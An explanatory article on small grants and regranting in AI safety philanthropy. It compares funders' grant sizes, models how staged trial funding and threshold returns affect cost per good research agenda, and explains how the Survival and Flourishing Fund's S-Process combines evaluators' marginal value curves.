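# Small grants and regranting in AI safety: do they start research agendas or spread money too thin?

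## Who makes small grants in AI safety, and why scale matters

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists fund a large part of it, and most of their money goes to established organisations in grants of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A few funders make small grants, meaning up to about $150,000 and often far less, usually to one person or a project that has barely started. Such a grant might cover a few months of a researcher's living costs, some computing time or a first workshop.

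Funders who make small grants hope that some will start research agendas, meaning lines of work with their own problem and method, pursued over years by one or more people. Small grants may start agendas that later grow large enough to matter, or they may leave most of the work below a useful size. The answer depends partly on what became of the grants and partly on how the value of research rises with funding.

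### Who pays, who decides and who may apply

The oldest of these funders was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement to give where it does the most good, started it in 2017 and ran it on donations. Anyone with an early-stage project could apply at any time, without an introduction. The managers who chose the grants mostly had other jobs in the field, such as running organisations or doing technical research. One of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (August 2026) that this was deliberate, since full-time grantmakers have little contact with the work they judge. That same month, the Centre's grantmaking arm, EA Funds, opened a successor called the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and about $1 million of seed money. It accepts applications from individuals,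 new organisations and existing organisations with a new idea, and expects its grants to be typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000.

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where applicants post proposals publicly and anyone can help fund them. It also runs a regranting programme, in which chosen individuals, called regrantors, each get a budget and use their own judgement to make grants from it. An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million for the first round, according to Manifund, and by 2025 each budget was $100,000 or more. Manifund's staff review the regrantors' recommendations before paying out the grants. Applicants need only post a proposal, but regrantors also look for projects themselves. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public list of the grants with the regrantors' reasons, includes a $200,000 grant from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to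 Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Nanda wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply.

BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation and made almost no grants until 2026. Its staff decide which applications to fund. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* describes the programme behind most of its awards, which offers up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes to apply for, and gives a decision in about five days. Three other programmes, for career changes, media work and new organisations, pay between $20,000 and $200,000. Applicants need not have taken a BlueDot course, although course participants and active members of the field are more likely to get a Rapid Grant. BlueDot cannot send money to about two dozen countries, including China and India.

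The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes larger sums. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was its only funder in 2025. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, assessed that year's applications, and a procedure called the S-Process combined their separate priorities into one list of grants. Nearly every recipient is an organisation or a researcher whose money goes through one. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who helped to run the LTFF, announced Lightcone Commons, a platform that lets any number of funders use a version of the S-Process at once. Its evaluators may recommend organisations that never applied.

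Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is included here for contrast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who gives what, ranks it as by far the largest funder in the field. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, and its staff decide which grants to make. It has some open calls but finds most of its grantees through its own research.

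The same few donors fund a good deal of this. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 as three years of general support. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the SFF's 2026 Main Round, with $29.03 million coming from Moskovitz and $34.10 million from Tallinn. Both men also funded the first round of Lightcone Commons. The argument over grant size is therefore, to a fair extent, about how a handful of donors should divide their own money between large and small recipients, and less about disagreement between groups of donors than it might seem.

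### How large the grants are

The table gives each funder's total, number of grants and average grant size. The LTFF's figures come from EA Funds, and those for regranting and the last two rows come from Manifund. The BlueDot row is the sum of the four running totals in BlueDot's *Grants*. The SFF published its own 2025 figures.

| Funder and period | Total | Grants | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
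| LTFF, 2017 to August 2026 | just under $35M | 820+ | $35M ÷ 820 ≈ $43,000 |
| Manifund regranting, 2023 to June 2026 | $5.1M | 331 | $5.1M ÷ 331 ≈ $15,000 |
| BlueDot, all programmes, to 23 November 2026 | $11.9M | 1,473 | $11.9M ÷ 1,473 ≈ $8,100 |
| SFF, 2025 round | $34.33M | 88 | $34.33M ÷ 88 ≈ $390,000 |
| SFF, 2026 Main Round, as of 15 October 2026 | $63.13M | 115 | $63.13M ÷ 115 ≈ $549,000 |
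| Coefficient Giving, 2025, as of 15 October 2026 | $409.3M | 232 | $409.3M ÷ 232 ≈ $1.8M |

The SFF differs from the other funders that people accuse of spreading money thin because its grants are mostly not small. It made 88 grants in one round, to recipients ranging from a three-person research group to the RAND Corporation, but the median in 2025 was about $240,000. Only 30 of the 88 were at or below $150,000, and those 30 took about 7% of the money, while the eight grants of $1 million or more took about a third. These figures are for recommended grants, and about $9.7 million of the total depended on recipients raising matching donations elsewhere. Objections to $10,000 grants therefore don't apply to the SFF, and a success that the SFF paid for is weak evidence in favour of $10,000 grants.

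BlueDot's mean grant size is of little use, because hardly any of its grants are close to it. Its 1,359 Rapid Grants average about $3,200, while its 84 career grants average about $63,000 and its 19 seed grants for new projects and organisations about $79,000. Rapid Grants make up 92% of the awards but only a little over a third of the dollars. Each type needs to be evaluated separately, because a plane ticket to a conference is unlikely to produce the same results as a year's salary.

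The number of regrants overstates how widely the money is spread, because several regrantors often fund the same project. The 331 grants went to 201 projects, which received a mean of about $25,000 each. Funding was also uneven across projects. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, regrantors gave out $2.0 million in 146 grants, and the eight best-funded projects got a little over half of it.

The LTFF row mostly describes the years before 2025. Through 2024 the fund gave $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, but in 2025 it recorded only 20 grants, totalling $1.2 million. The Transformative AI Fund had published none of its own grants by 1 November 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell how it compares. Meanwhile, BlueDot has taken over much of the grant volume. Coefficient transferred a programme of career development and transition funding to BlueDot in September 2026, and between 1 and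 23 November BlueDot's count of Rapid Grants rose by 178, or about eight a day.

Coefficient's figure combines two of its funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, and Manifund notes that the public database leaves out some very large awards. The AI fund alone averages about $1.7 million a grant, so the contrast in grant size remains when the other fund is excluded.

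The LTFF, Manifund's regrantors and BlueDot have together made about 2,600 grants worth some $52 million, part of it for work outside AI safety. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million to an organisation named Resolution. It has also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. One year of that commitment is about what the LTFF gave away in its whole existence. If all the money for small grants had gone to large teams instead, those teams would look only slightly different. Small grants did take up a lot of people's time, and the stronger worry is probably that hundreds of capable researchers spent months on work that never got big enough to be useful.

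### Why the shape of the returns matters

Suppose a funder has $2 million and forty equally promising projects. The funder can give each project $50,000 or give all the money to one.

Suppose each dollar helps a project less than the dollar before it, which economists call diminishing returns. For example, a project's output might equal the square root of its funding in thousands of dollars. A project with $50,000 would then produce about 7.1 units of useful work, and $2 million split among forty such projects would produce about 283. The same $2 million given to one project would produce about 45, so splitting it produces more than six times as much. Dividing the money among more projects would increase the difference.

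If the same rule holds but a project with less than $1 million produces nothing useful, the forty projects produce zero and the single large one still produces 45. A project might have such a minimum because it needs several specialists at once, or a large amount of computing before the first experiment can run.

This is an extreme version of S-shaped returns, which rise slowly at first, then steeply past a threshold, then level off. In practice the early part of the curve would rarely be perfectly flat, and a project funded at half the threshold would produce some results, but the same kind of reversal would occur. Two funders can agree on every fact about the forty applicants and still make opposite decisions because one believes in the first curve and the other in the second.

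A threshold is a reason to make grants large enough to pass it, but not to make them as large as possible. In the second case, two projects with $1 million each produce about 63 units, more than one project with $2 million. Returns diminish once a project is past the threshold, so the next dollar does more good bringing another project up to it. If projects are equally good, the best grant size is the one that yields the most value per dollar. Under the first curve that is the smallest grant the funder can practically make, and under the second it is $1 million. The amount needed will differ between kinds of work. A mathematician working alone may need only a salary, whereas a group that trains its own large models may need millions before it learns anything.

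In September 2025 the regrantor Joel Becker paid $32,000 for one person's three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. At that rate, $50,000 would fund less than five months of one person's work, and $1 million would fund one person for nearly eight years or a team of eight for nearly a year.

The example leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, projects are not equally promising, and a funder who spreads money over forty of them has to accept the fortieth-best. That weakens the case for spreading, even where returns diminish from the first dollar. Second, the example treats the grant as the project's entire budget, when often it is only a part, and this weakens the case against spreading. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, got $135,000 from four regrantors in the 2025 cycle, in grants of between $10,000 and $50,000. The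 SFF's evaluators recommended $1.3 million for it in the same year. A $10,000 contribution to an organisation of that size is a small grant but not evidence about whether small projects are viable, so counting small grants overstates the amount of small-scale work.

### What has to reach the threshold

An agenda's minimum useful scale, or critical mass, is the size below which it produces little of value. One can measure it in people or money, but it is less obvious whose people and money to count.

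An organisation can fall short of a useful size. Three researchers may be too few to share out the engineering, management and fundraising, in which case the remedy is a bigger grant or a merger with another group. But a research agenda can reach a useful size even if no single organisation does, as long as several groups work on the same problem and use one another's results. Colleagues in different cities can check proofs, share software and train newcomers, but they will find it harder to share a payroll, or a computing budget that is only useful if it isn't divided.

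The two ways of counting give different results for the agent foundations grants on the SFF's 2025 list. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it takes for a system to hold beliefs and pursue goals. At least six recipients work on it or close to it: the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the Eisenstat Research Program, James Payor, John Wentworth and David Lorell. The evaluators recommended between $140,000 and $593,000 for each, and about $1.67 million in total. Each amount is below the invented threshold of $1 million, but the total is above it. Whether it is fair to add them up depends on how much the recipients build on each other's work. The money is thinly spread if they are running six separate programmes under a shared label, but it may not be if they are working on one agenda.

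Supporters of spreading money widely argue that useful work can begin with one person and a few months' pay, that nobody can reliably predict which projects will succeed, and that larger funders will support those that do. Others would rather concentrate the money, because they think most work begun this way never grows large enough to produce useful results and the same people and money would achieve more in fewer, larger teams.

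## The case for small first grants

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, writes in its closing announcement that few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began in 2017, and that by 2026 several funders were making many, for technical research, policy and career changes. But his reasons for stopping mostly concern the people who ran the fund. He and the other managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. A good share of the grants that most excited him were also legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund, because they went to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy. He does not argue that small early grants had stopped being worth making. Up to three-quarters of the fund's remaining money is going out through Lightcone Commons, which has taken in most of its applications, and the rest is seed money for the Transformative AI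 Fund.

### What a first $25,000 can do

When EA Funds launched the new fund, it argued that most organisations start with small grants and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all. At the rate of the $32,000 regrant mentioned earlier, $25,000 pays for about ten weeks of one person's time. Larger grants to established organisations depend on someone having funded that early work. Funding at this size is often all-or-nothing, according to the fund's own page, *Transformative AI Fund*. Applicants who can't get the money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job that matters less.

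Large funders make few grants this small. EA Funds accepts that, at their scale, it is rarely practical to assess small requests or reply within weeks. Astralis Foundation's autumn 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. But Coefficient Giving once recommended $5,000 for an overview of AI safety in 2024, after a post by Austin Chen of Manifund brought the project to its attention, although the project would have been eligible for one of its open calls.

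Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains why early money is scarce. Investors in companies want to go first, because early money buys the most equity. Donors would rather go last, because if someone else pays for a project, they can spend their own money on things that only they care about. A project that every donor wants funded can therefore wait a long time for its first cheque.

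EA Funds also argues for letting anyone apply, because a funder that decides what should exist and then looks for someone to build it will do well with ideas it already knows about but miss the rest. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be for things it wouldn't have known to ask for, though this is still only a forecast.

The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few large successes to make up for the rest. Grantmakers call this hits-based giving. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some LTFF managers still make grants, takes the same view, and its *Our grantmaking process* compares hits-based giving to venture capital. Unlike a venture capitalist, though, a grantmaker gets no financial return and can't identify successes by a rising share price, so somebody has to judge which grants succeeded.

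### What the LTFF's open call funded

The fund's payout reports, in which managers explained their grants, show how mixed the applications were. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covers a round in which 34 grantees received about $2.1 million. The fund accepted 54% of the applications that passed a first look. It agreed to pay $250,000 towards a biology degree in San Diego, $50,000 to a campaign for a different voting system in American cities, and $27,000 for a study of which islands could feed themselves after a nuclear winter.

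By 2023 most of the grants concerned AI. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, list more than a hundred, from $500 for a laptop to $275,000 for a platform for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Three grants from the two reports show what the money could buy:

- Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing time for a first technical project in AI safety. Clymer wanted to know whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They don't do so reliably, and Clymer published a paper and a benchmark showing this.
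- An applicant using the pseudonym Gurkenglas received $14,125 for three months' work on a tool to show what the parts of a neural network do. Adam Gleave, the manager responsible, thought the idea speculative but worth funding, and worth renewing "if the results show promise".
- Palisade Research, a new organisation, received $98,000 in July 2023. This covered running costs and six months' pay for its founder, Jeffrey Ladish. The plan was to study how AI systems could be used for attack, build two or three demonstrations for policymakers, apply for charitable status and hire two part-time assistants.

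The Palisade grant is the kind that the Transformative AI Fund's argument is about, but it was unusual. At least twenty of the grants in the 2023–24 report paid for study, retraining or a degree, and many others were stipends for individuals to continue a project. These may have been good uses of money, but they were bets on people, which can succeed even if the person's first idea fails. The report is also weak evidence that an open call finds people whom funders wouldn't otherwise know about. At least a dozen of the grants supported people continuing work from MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, or preparing to enter it. Other funders could have found those people by asking MATS.

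The managers also applied the logic of hits to individual applications. If one of them was very excited about an application and the others were neutral, the fund leaned towards approving it. It gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers to the field, even though two of the managers who had looked closely weren't convinced. They reasoned that one person's enthusiasm is a better sign of a possible large success than everyone's mild approval. This approach also funds more failures, which a believer in hits should be willing to accept.

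In at least one case, the LTFF kept funding a researcher as the work continued. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, had already received LTFF money when the fund's managers recommended in late 2021 that a private donor give another $50,000. The LTFF gave Wentworth $200,000 for a year in January 2024, and in 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell were on the SFF's list of grants. So an agenda can progress from small grants to larger ones, although in this case the increase took more than three years and the funding was still well below a million dollars a year.

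### More money than places to put it

Until recently, people defended small grants mainly as a way to find good ideas. EA Funds now puts as much weight on absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field's existing organisations and people can use well. It expects far more money to arrive than AI safety can currently absorb.

In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated how much AI wealth could go to philanthropy by adding up three pools of money as of May 2026. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion, and its employees had perhaps $60 billion set aside for charity. The total is $370 billion, so if the owners want to spend a tenth of it each year, they will need to find $37 billion worth of things to fund. If the two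 companies double in value and the owners spend 15% a year, they will need to find about $100 billion worth. For comparison, $50 billion a year would pay for 67 organisations the size of Coefficient Giving.

The 10% is doubtful because the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier periods of concentrated wealth, even after public campaigns, according to one contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Applied to Ransohoff's $370 billion, that would be $3.7–5.6 billion. The same contributor thinks Ransohoff's estimate could also be far too low. Even $3.7 billion is about nine times what Coefficient's two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks gave in 2025, though AI safety would get only part of it. Fairless (2026), who writes as a sceptic in *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, still finds it hard to believe that nothing much will change. The case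 for preparing therefore doesn't depend on Ransohoff's figure being close to right.

People in the field disagree about what will run short. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that without more grantmakers, much of the new money could take years to spend. Parikh doubts that evaluation time is the main limit. He would rather see the field get better at noticing important things that others have overlooked, and then acting on them. EA Funds thinks the field is short of organisations. Plenty of courses and fellowships train people, but much less helps them start something that could employ others.

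EA Funds argues that reliable early money leads more people to try founding organisations, because most potential founders are weighing a safe job against months of uncertain fundraising. This is its reply to the objection that organisations need founders and a grant can't create them. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) provides a little evidence for EA Funds' view. The organisers of a new two-week programme for founders got funding and set out to launch within days. In the first two days they had five sign-ups, three of them spam. About five days later they had 30 participants whom they rated highly, and were turning good people away. Joining a two-week programme is much easier than running an organisation, so this shows that people are interested, but not yet that more of them will become founders.

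If the field lacks organisations, somebody has to start them before the money comes. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will largely decide whether the field is big enough in time. It also cites Coefficient Giving, which in 2026 raised its funding for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. Part of the aim was to give future donors places to give. The analogy is loose, because many of those charities already know how to spend more, while new AI safety organisations would first have to find out whether their idea works.

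### Staged funding in numbers

The arguments about hits and absorptive capacity both depend on staged funding, in which a funder pays for many cheap trials and then puts large sums into the ones that look good. A model with invented numbers shows why this can work well.

Suppose there are 100 possible research agendas, and five are good enough to justify full-scale funding, which costs $10 million per agenda. A funder who can't tell them apart and scales up all 100 spends $1 billion to get five good ones, or $200 million each. Choosing a few at random costs less in total, but the average cost per good agenda is the same.

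Now suppose the funder first gives every agenda a $50,000 trial, for a total of $5 million, and 60% of the good agendas and 5% of the bad ones pass. That makes 3 good agendas and 4.75 bad ones, which cost $77.5 million to scale. Including the trials, the funder spends $82.5 million, or $27.5 million for each good agenda, about a seventh of the cost without trials.

The same result can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the share of agendas that are good, *t* the share of good ones that a trial flags, *f* the share of bad ones that it flags, *c* the cost of a trial and *S* the cost of scaling. Then:

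cost per good agenda scaled = *c* / (*p* × *t*) + *S* + *S* × *f* × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *t*)

With the numbers above, the three terms are $1.7 million for trials, $10 million for the good agenda itself and $15.8 million for scaling bad agendas that passed their trials. If each trial cost three times as much, at $150,000, but only half as many bad agendas passed, the total would fall to $22.9 million. Under this model, the accuracy of the trials therefore matters much more than their cost.

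The drawback is that two of the five good agendas fail their trials and disappear. That hardly matters if the five are about equally valuable. But proponents of hits-based giving think that one agenda may be worth more than the other four together, and in that case there is a 40% chance that the trials eliminate it.

The model also omits some benefits and costs. A failed trial may still train a researcher or produce a useful paper, as Clymer's $1,500 grant did. But 100 trials at the $32,000 regrant's rate of pay would take about 39 person-years of work, most of it on agendas that the funder then drops.

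### Where the model breaks

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Good agendas scaled | Total cost | Cost per good agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials; all 100 scaled | 5 | $1,000M | $200M |
| $50,000 trials, as above | 3 | $82.5M | $27.5M |
| Three of the five good agendas show nothing at $50,000 | 1.35 | $66M | $49M |
| Trials need $1 million each to be as accurate | 3 | $177.5M | $59M |
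| Larger funders take up one flagged agenda in three | 1 | $30.8M | $30.8M |
| One bad agenda in five passes | 3 | $225M | $75M |
| Bad agendas pass as often as good ones (60%) | 3 | $605M | $202M |

Some research may need more than $50,000 to show useful results, so a good agenda would produce no more in its trial than a bad one. If this is true of three of the five good agendas, and they pass only as often as bad ones, the cost per good agenda rises to $49 million. That is still far below the $200 million it would be without trials, but the funder loses nearly all of the work that needs a large budget to show results, and never finds out what it missed. Even trials of $1 million each would bring the cost per good agenda down to $59 million, so the need for scale is a reason to make trials larger rather than abandon staged funding.

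In October 2023 the LTFF awarded Logan Smith $40,000 and Hoagy Cunningham about $36,000 for work on sparse autoencoders, a method of splitting a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The AI company Anthropic published similar research at around the same time. Linchuan Zhang, the main writer of the fund's payout report, thought that the independent work and Anthropic's together were among the most meaningful advances of the year. Zhang and colleagues record that a senior figure in the field who read a draft strongly disagreed. In that person's view, Anthropic had given other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent work had settled nothing. Zhang found this plausible but did not feel qualified to decide. If the critic was right, researchers working on small grants had a promising method but couldn't show that it was promising.

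Even an accurate trial achieves little if nobody provides follow-on funding. If larger funders take up only one flagged agenda in three, the cost per good agenda barely changes, but the number of good agendas scaled falls from three to one. If they take up none, the $5 million has bought some papers and some experience. Most funders of trials can't pay for the next stage. The $5 million is a little more than the LTFF gave away in an average year, but the $77.5 million is more than twice what it gave away in its whole existence. The Transformative AI Fund doesn't expect to make any grant above about $1 million.

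A funder can avoid the problem by promising the second stage before the first begins. Laude Moonshots, an American science programme with some public money, gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for a $10 million round. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, objects that this runs science like a startup accelerator, including a demo day. But the teams know that the larger sum exists, while someone with a $25,000 grant in AI safety has to hope that a different funder will be interested later.

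If Ransohoff's forecast is even roughly right, there will be plenty of follow-on money, but that money depends on the fortunes of a few companies. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied an expected $40 billion a year to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, but its shares could fall. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on AI. If so, such a fall would make the field's old and new donors poorer at the same time, just as many small projects were looking for larger grants.

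The model's weakest assumption is that only 5% of bad agendas pass. If 20% do, the cost per good agenda is $75 million, and if bad agendas pass as often as good ones, the trials are worthless. More than 5% could plausibly pass, because three months of work seldom produces a conclusive result. An evaluator therefore goes by how well the researcher writes, who recommends them and whether the topic is in fashion, and a bad agenda can do well on all three.

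Interpretability shows how hard it is to tell whether a trial grant backed a good agenda. The LTFF's early grants in the area did very well if judged by follow-on funding. In the same payout report, the managers said they were raising their bar for one branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, because advances by their grantees and others had helped to attract money and jobs from elsewhere. But Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whose laboratory works on a different agenda, wrote in a reply to Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people who worked on it could have been doing something better. If he is right, the trials drew attention to the wrong agenda, which larger funders and the field then scaled up. Zhang and the laboratories that hired these researchers evidently saw it differently. So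 even after years of full-scale work, funders have no agreed answer against which to check the results of a three-month trial.

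## How the S-Process combines evaluators who disagree

Experts on mechanistic interpretability still disagree about whether it deserved to grow as it did. A funder with several such advisers needs a rule for turning their disagreement into a list of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-Process rather than funding what all its evaluators find acceptable. Each evaluator in effect gets part of the money and spends it on the projects they like best. The *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, even if the others are not.

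### Why one enthusiast can be enough

Evaluators tend to disagree about unusual projects. Suppose each evaluator, judging independently, has a 30% chance of being excited by a good but unusual research agenda and a 5% chance of being excited by a bad one. The table shows how often each kind of agenda would pass under different rules.

| Rule | Good agenda passes | Bad agenda passes |
|---|---|---|
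| At least one of six evaluators is excited | 88% | 26% |
| At least four of six are excited | 7% | 0.01% |
| All six are excited | 0.07% | almost never |
| At least one of twelve is excited | 99% | 46% |

In the earlier example of 100 agendas, five were good and 95 bad. If one excited evaluator out of six is enough for an agenda to pass, an average of 4.4 good agendas and 25 bad ones pass. If four excited evaluators are needed, hardly any bad agendas pass, but an average of only 0.35 good ones do, or about one for every three such batches. Someone who thinks that one success can make up for dozens of failures should prefer the first rule.

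Funding whatever excites any one evaluator works less well as the panel grows. With twelve evaluators, the number SFF had in 2025, 4.9 good agendas and 44 bad ones would excite at least one of them. Going from six evaluators to twelve adds half a good agenda and more than 18 bad ones. In practice, limited budgets keep out many projects that only mildly interest one person, so fewer bad agendas would be funded than these figures imply.

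The larger doubt is whether the evaluators think independently. Six evaluators with the same blind spots find little that one would have missed. In SFF's second round of 2021, most of the evaluators thought largely in the terms of effective altruism, the movement to give where it does the most good, and most of the money went to organisations with explicit ties to it. So the S-Process can fund projects that evaluators disagree about only to the extent that the funder has invited people who disagree.

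In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still thinks the usual alternatives are worse. Mowshowitz writes about AI and has been an SFF evaluator four times. He expects that new donors left to themselves will mostly choose safe, easily explained options or give to cautious intermediaries that all make the same mistakes, and will miss odd or small projects.

If any one person can act alone, so can the most mistaken optimist, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The S-Process formula treats an evaluator who thinks a project would do harm the same as one who finds it dull, because neither gives it money and neither can stop others from funding it. In 2021 an evaluator could at first keep a disputed grant off the public list, but could not block it. The evaluators unanimously agreed to give up the power to keep grants off the list, partly because not using it would have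 looked like approval. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, wanted people to be able to enter negative values that the others could see. That year, some evaluators were also persuaded not to fund several organisations they had meant to support but others thought harmful, and those organisations received nothing.

### From a curve to a grant

The S-Process relies mainly on marginal value functions, with which an evaluator states how much good each additional dollar to a project would do. The account below describes the 2021 round. Mowshowitz reports that the core of the process has not changed since, apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications.

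1. The funder invites the evaluators, who declare conflicts of interest. An evaluator with a conflict can answer questions about an organisation but can't fund it.
2. For each application, the evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve between those two points bends. Keeping money for a later round appears on the list too, as if it were another applicant.
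3. The funder sets similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each of them directs. In 2021 the evaluator who directed the most had about twice as much as the one who directed the least.
4. The software simulates the grants. Evaluators take turns to give away $1,000, and each turn goes to the project where that evaluator now values another $1,000 most.
5. The evaluators look at the simulated grants, vote on which projects to discuss, argue, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.

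In 2025 the funder could also adjust the final amounts.

In an invented round, Ana and Ben each direct $170,000 among three applicants. Values are per $1,000, and each curve falls in a straight line from its first-dollar value to zero at the useful maximum.

| Project | First-dollar value to Ana | First-dollar value to Ben | Useful maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 10 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Beacon | 6 | 6 | $300,000 |
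| Cedar | 0 | 10 | $200,000 |

Ana gives every turn to Atlas until it has $80,000, when another $1,000 for Atlas is worth 6 to her, the same as the first $1,000 for Beacon. Ben does the same with Cedar. From then on, each divides their money between their favourite and Beacon so that the next $1,000 is worth the same in both. They run out of money when that value has fallen to 4. Atlas and Cedar then have $120,000 each, and Beacon has $100,000, half from each evaluator.

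Other rules would divide the same $340,000 very differently.

| Rule | Atlas | Beacon | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Process | $120,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Average the two evaluators' curves, then fund the highest | $89,000 | $162,000 | $89,000 |
| Fund only what both value | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |

Beacon does worst under the S-Process, although it is the only project that both evaluators like. If Ben had no interest in Beacon, Ana would give it about $64,000. Ben's $50,000 raises the total by only $36,000, because Ana responds by moving some of her own money to Atlas.

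Ana could exploit this. If she understates how much she values Beacon and pays $30,000 instead of $50,000, Ben's turns make up part of the difference. Beacon loses about $14,000 and Atlas gains $20,000, which in this example leaves Ana slightly better off by her own true values. If she hides her interest entirely, Beacon loses so much that she ends up worse off than if she were honest. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who tried to game the process would be obvious to the other evaluators, and that SFF is good at shutting such people out.

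### Projects that are worth nothing until they are large

As long as every curve falls, taking the best next $1,000 each time gives a single evaluator the most valuable set of grants the money can buy. The method can go badly wrong when returns are S-shaped.

In the 2021 software, a marginal value function could only fall from the first dollar to the last useful one. An update planned at the time would have allowed curves of any shape, as long as they only fell. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the 2025 inputs as marginal utility functions but does not give a rule for their shape. The restriction probably still applies, since Mowshowitz says the core process is the same.

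Letting the curves rise would not solve the problem alone. Suppose a fourth applicant, Tower, produces 4,000 units of value once it has $500,000 and nothing before that. This averages 8 units per $1,000, which is more than Beacon produces at any point and more than Atlas produces with most of the money it could use. But while Tower has less than $499,000, another $1,000 adds no value, so a rule that always picks the highest next-dollar value never gives Tower any money. If Ana had $600,000 and entered Tower's true curve, she would fund Atlas and Beacon up to their useful maximums, get 1,900 units of value, and have $100,000 left over.

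To get around this, she can pretend that every $1,000 for Tower up to $500,000 is worth 8 and that any more is worth nothing. The software then gives Tower $500,000 and the rest to Atlas and Beacon. But this is safe only if she knows her budget, which the funder can change until late in the round.

| Ana's budget | Value produced with Tower's true curve | Value produced with the flattened curve |
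|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 1,900 | 4,760 |
| $400,000 | 1,830 | 360 |

With $400,000, the flattened curve gives $40,000 to Atlas and $360,000 to Tower, which needs another $140,000 before it can use the money. Ana sees the simulated amounts before the last meeting, so she can still find Tower the other $140,000 or drop Tower, and the funder can make a final adjustment. A sensible grant for a project with a threshold therefore depends on someone noticing the threshold.

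A milder version of the problem affects small projects. When the curve is a straight line, which was the default in 2021, the grant is

grant = *M* × (1 − *λ* / *v*)

where *M* is the useful maximum, *v* is the value of the first dollar and *λ* is the value of the next dollar when the money runs out. In Ana and Ben's round *λ* was 4. A researcher with a first-dollar value of 10 who needs exactly $100,000 would get $60,000, and the missing $40,000 is nearly four months' pay at the rate of the $32,000 regrant described earlier. An organisation with the same first-dollar value that could use $1 million would get $600,000.

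The formula gives the most to applicants who can make a believable case for spending a lot. Mowshowitz's advice to applicants after the 2021 round included asking for lots of money, though he was describing what worked, not what he wanted them to do. An evaluator can protect the researcher who needs $100,000 by keeping the curve high until just before that amount. In 2021 Mowshowitz considered extreme settings of this kind a hack, and rather dishonest if one takes the inputs seriously.

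### Small grants before the round ends

An SFF round takes about six to eight months, which is a long time for someone living on savings. SFF therefore also makes speculation grants, which a single "Speculator" can approve before the evaluators decide. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the Speculators. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval.

A speculation grant also guarantees the applicant a place in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Evaluators can add applicants without one but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications they assessed in past rounds had one. An unusual project therefore usually needs one Speculator to like it and then one evaluator, possibly for different reasons.

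If the round later funds the project, the Speculator gets the money back. Suppose a Speculator gives $20,000 and the evaluators then recommend $100,000. The first $20,000 returns to the Speculator's budget to be used again, and the project receives another $80,000. Speculators who keep choosing projects that the evaluators reject run out of money, so they have a reason to predict the evaluators' tastes. But one keen evaluator can be enough to get a project funded, so Speculators can still choose controversial projects and need only avoid those that nobody on the panel will want.

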